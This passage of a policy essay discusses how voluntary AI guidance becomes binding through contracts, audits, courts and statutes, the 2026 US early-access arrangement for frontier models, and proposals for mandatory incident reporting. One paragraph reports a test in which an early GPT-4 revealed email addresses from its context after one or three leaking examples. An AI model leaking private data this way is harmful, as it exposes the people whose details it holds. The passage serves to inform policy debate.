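| Court | A judge uses the text to decide what reasonable care required | Apparently no ruling on agents yet |
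| Adoption into law | A statute requires what was once voluntary | California's law on safety frameworks |

Guidance often makes poor contract language. IMDA frequently advises organisations to "consider" a control, so a supplier that considered a payment cap and rejected it could claim to have complied. A contract citing IMDA's framework would also need to give the version's date, because two versions are numbered 1.5. A buyer would do better to name the exact controls it wants in the contract.

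A certificate's usefulness depends on the test behind it. Galdon Clavell and colleagues note that ISO/IEC 42001 covers an organisation's management processes, not the measured behaviour of its AI. A certified organisation could therefore still have an agent that pays false claims. Their worked example shows how much the choice of test matters. In published tests, an early version of GPT-4 never revealed email addresses from its context when the prompt contained no examples of leaking, so an inspector who ran only that test would have passed it. The model revealed them 51% of the time after one example and 84% after three.

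An insurer would have more reason than most inspectors to test carefully, because it would pay for mistakes. But it would need data on past losses to set a sensible price, and companies that keep their agents' failures private make those data scarce.

In court, guidance could help either side. After a data leak, a customer's lawyer might argue that a careful shop would have followed IMDA's advice, while a shop that had followed it could cite it in its defence. In its case against OpenAI, California alleges that the company misled the public with its own assurance that it ran its tests under strict control. A company's voluntary statements can therefore become evidence against it, but this also gives companies a reason to promise less.

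The clearest examples of voluntary guidance gaining force are those where it was adopted into law. AI companies began publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. Since 1 January 2026, California has required large developers to publish one, and to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires its signatories to maintain a framework and send each update to the EU's AI Office.

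A document written to comply with a law can be weaker than the voluntary one. Just before California's law took effect, Anthropic published a separate compliance document instead of submitting its Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher considers the new document much thinner and says it attaches no binding safeguards to its risk levels. The maximum penalty under the law is $1 million per violation, which is small for companies of this size. Zhu's data also show no improvement in how clearly companies disclose changes to their documents. Companies failed to clearly identify 60% of material changes in the three revisions before the law took effect and 67% in the five after it, though eight revisions are too few to judge the law's effect.

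### Early government access in the United States

The US government's arrangement for testing the most capable AI models is formally voluntary. Trump's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), told agencies to design a "voluntary framework" with developers. The NSA director uses classified tests of models' cyber capabilities to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners. The order states that nothing in its section on the framework authorises mandatory licensing.

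| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 June | Trump signed the order |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which ended public access to them until 1 July |
| 26 June | OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 launch to a small group of partners at the government's request |
| 8 July | Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the green light for a broad launch |
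| Early August | The administration reportedly finished the framework but didn't publish it |

Conner (2026) calls the result a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare. In the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, he argues that together, the steps amount to licensing, though no single one does. Conner's think tank is a persistent critic of Trump, but others with different politics agree with him. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had already described the programme in June as an involuntary system of preapproval.

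The administration disagrees, and a White House official told CNBC that it doesn't approve private companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). The export controls also came almost two months before the framework was ready, so they can't have been a punishment for refusing to join it.

A better test of whether the arrangement is voluntary is whether a developer could refuse without losing something the government controls. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited launch "bad news". RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that the company said it didn't want this kind of access process to become "the long-term default". OpenAI agreed anyway, two weeks after the government had forced a competitor to withdraw its models. That doesn't prove anyone threatened OpenAI, but the company had good reason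 to expect that refusing would hurt it, so its participation was less voluntary than the text of the order suggests.

"Licensing" is also an imprecise term, because a licensing law would normally set out the criteria and let an applicant challenge a refusal. Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, argues that the order relies on broad executive discretion and is meant to bypass ordinary rulemaking and accountability. Axios' *AI+ Government* similarly describes "case-by-case interventions without clear rules". Developers may have less protection in this respect than under a licensing law.

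Singapore's framework is much more voluntary than the American arrangement. IMDA publishes the text, and the shop doesn't need anyone's approval to launch its refund agent. But the American arrangement could still affect the shop. If the agent had run on Fable, the shop would have lost access to the model on 12 June, and staff would have had to process refunds by hand.

### Calls for mandatory rules

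The July break-in led to new calls for legislation. Mehta (2026) argues in *Out of Bounds* that the break-in exposed deep flaws in AI companies' security and in how governments oversee them. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research institute, said voluntary reports from AI companies "have proven insufficient". Arnold wants mandatory incident reporting, powers to investigate serious cases and more information about how companies use AI internally.

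Others want to build on the June order. Olaizola Rosenblat thinks the order created the basis of a workable system but should have made it mandatory (*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, 2026). Conner wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure and court review.

Gallagher is more concerned with who writes the standards. An auditor who checks a company against its own weak rules will usually pass it. In American accounting, an independent board writes the rules and a federal regulator oversees the board. Gallagher suggests a similar arrangement for AI.

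Some companies have responded with more promises. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down and committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access, according to *Who Can Say No?* (2026). Such access could reveal much more than a company's own report, but Anthropic could withdraw it, as it withdrew its commitment to pause.

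The usual argument against detailed legislation is that officials can't write good technical standards for AI because it changes so quickly. Gallagher attributes this view to the policy writer Dean Ball, who thinks California's law is better for leaving the content of safety frameworks open. Gallagher accepts that policymakers shouldn't write the technical details, but doesn't think the companies should either.

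The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, worries that a government with power over model releases could demand political concessions from developers. It prefers the existing voluntary tests at NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to which Anthropic and OpenAI have submitted models since 2024. The events of June make this worry more credible, but they also weaken the institute's conclusion, because the government restricted models without a licensing statute. A law with published criteria and a right to go to court might limit officials as well as companies.

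Strict laws don't guarantee that companies will be careful. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave its lowest grade to Mistral, which is based in the EU, a leader in AI safety regulation. But this is one company, and the EU's AI Act won't apply in full until 2027.

Of these proposals, mandatory incident reporting has the strongest case. It doesn't tell companies how to build an agent, so it shouldn't become outdated as quickly as a technical rule, and it would help victims and regulators use the laws they already have. It could also apply only to developers testing highly capable agents, so the shop would be exempt.

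A reporting law would still need a clear definition of an incident. Some of the gap between OpenAI's 80 incidents and the 27 it disclosed could come from different ways of counting. Legislators could start from the definitions of control incidents and near-misses in the October voluntary practices from NIST, NSA and CISA.
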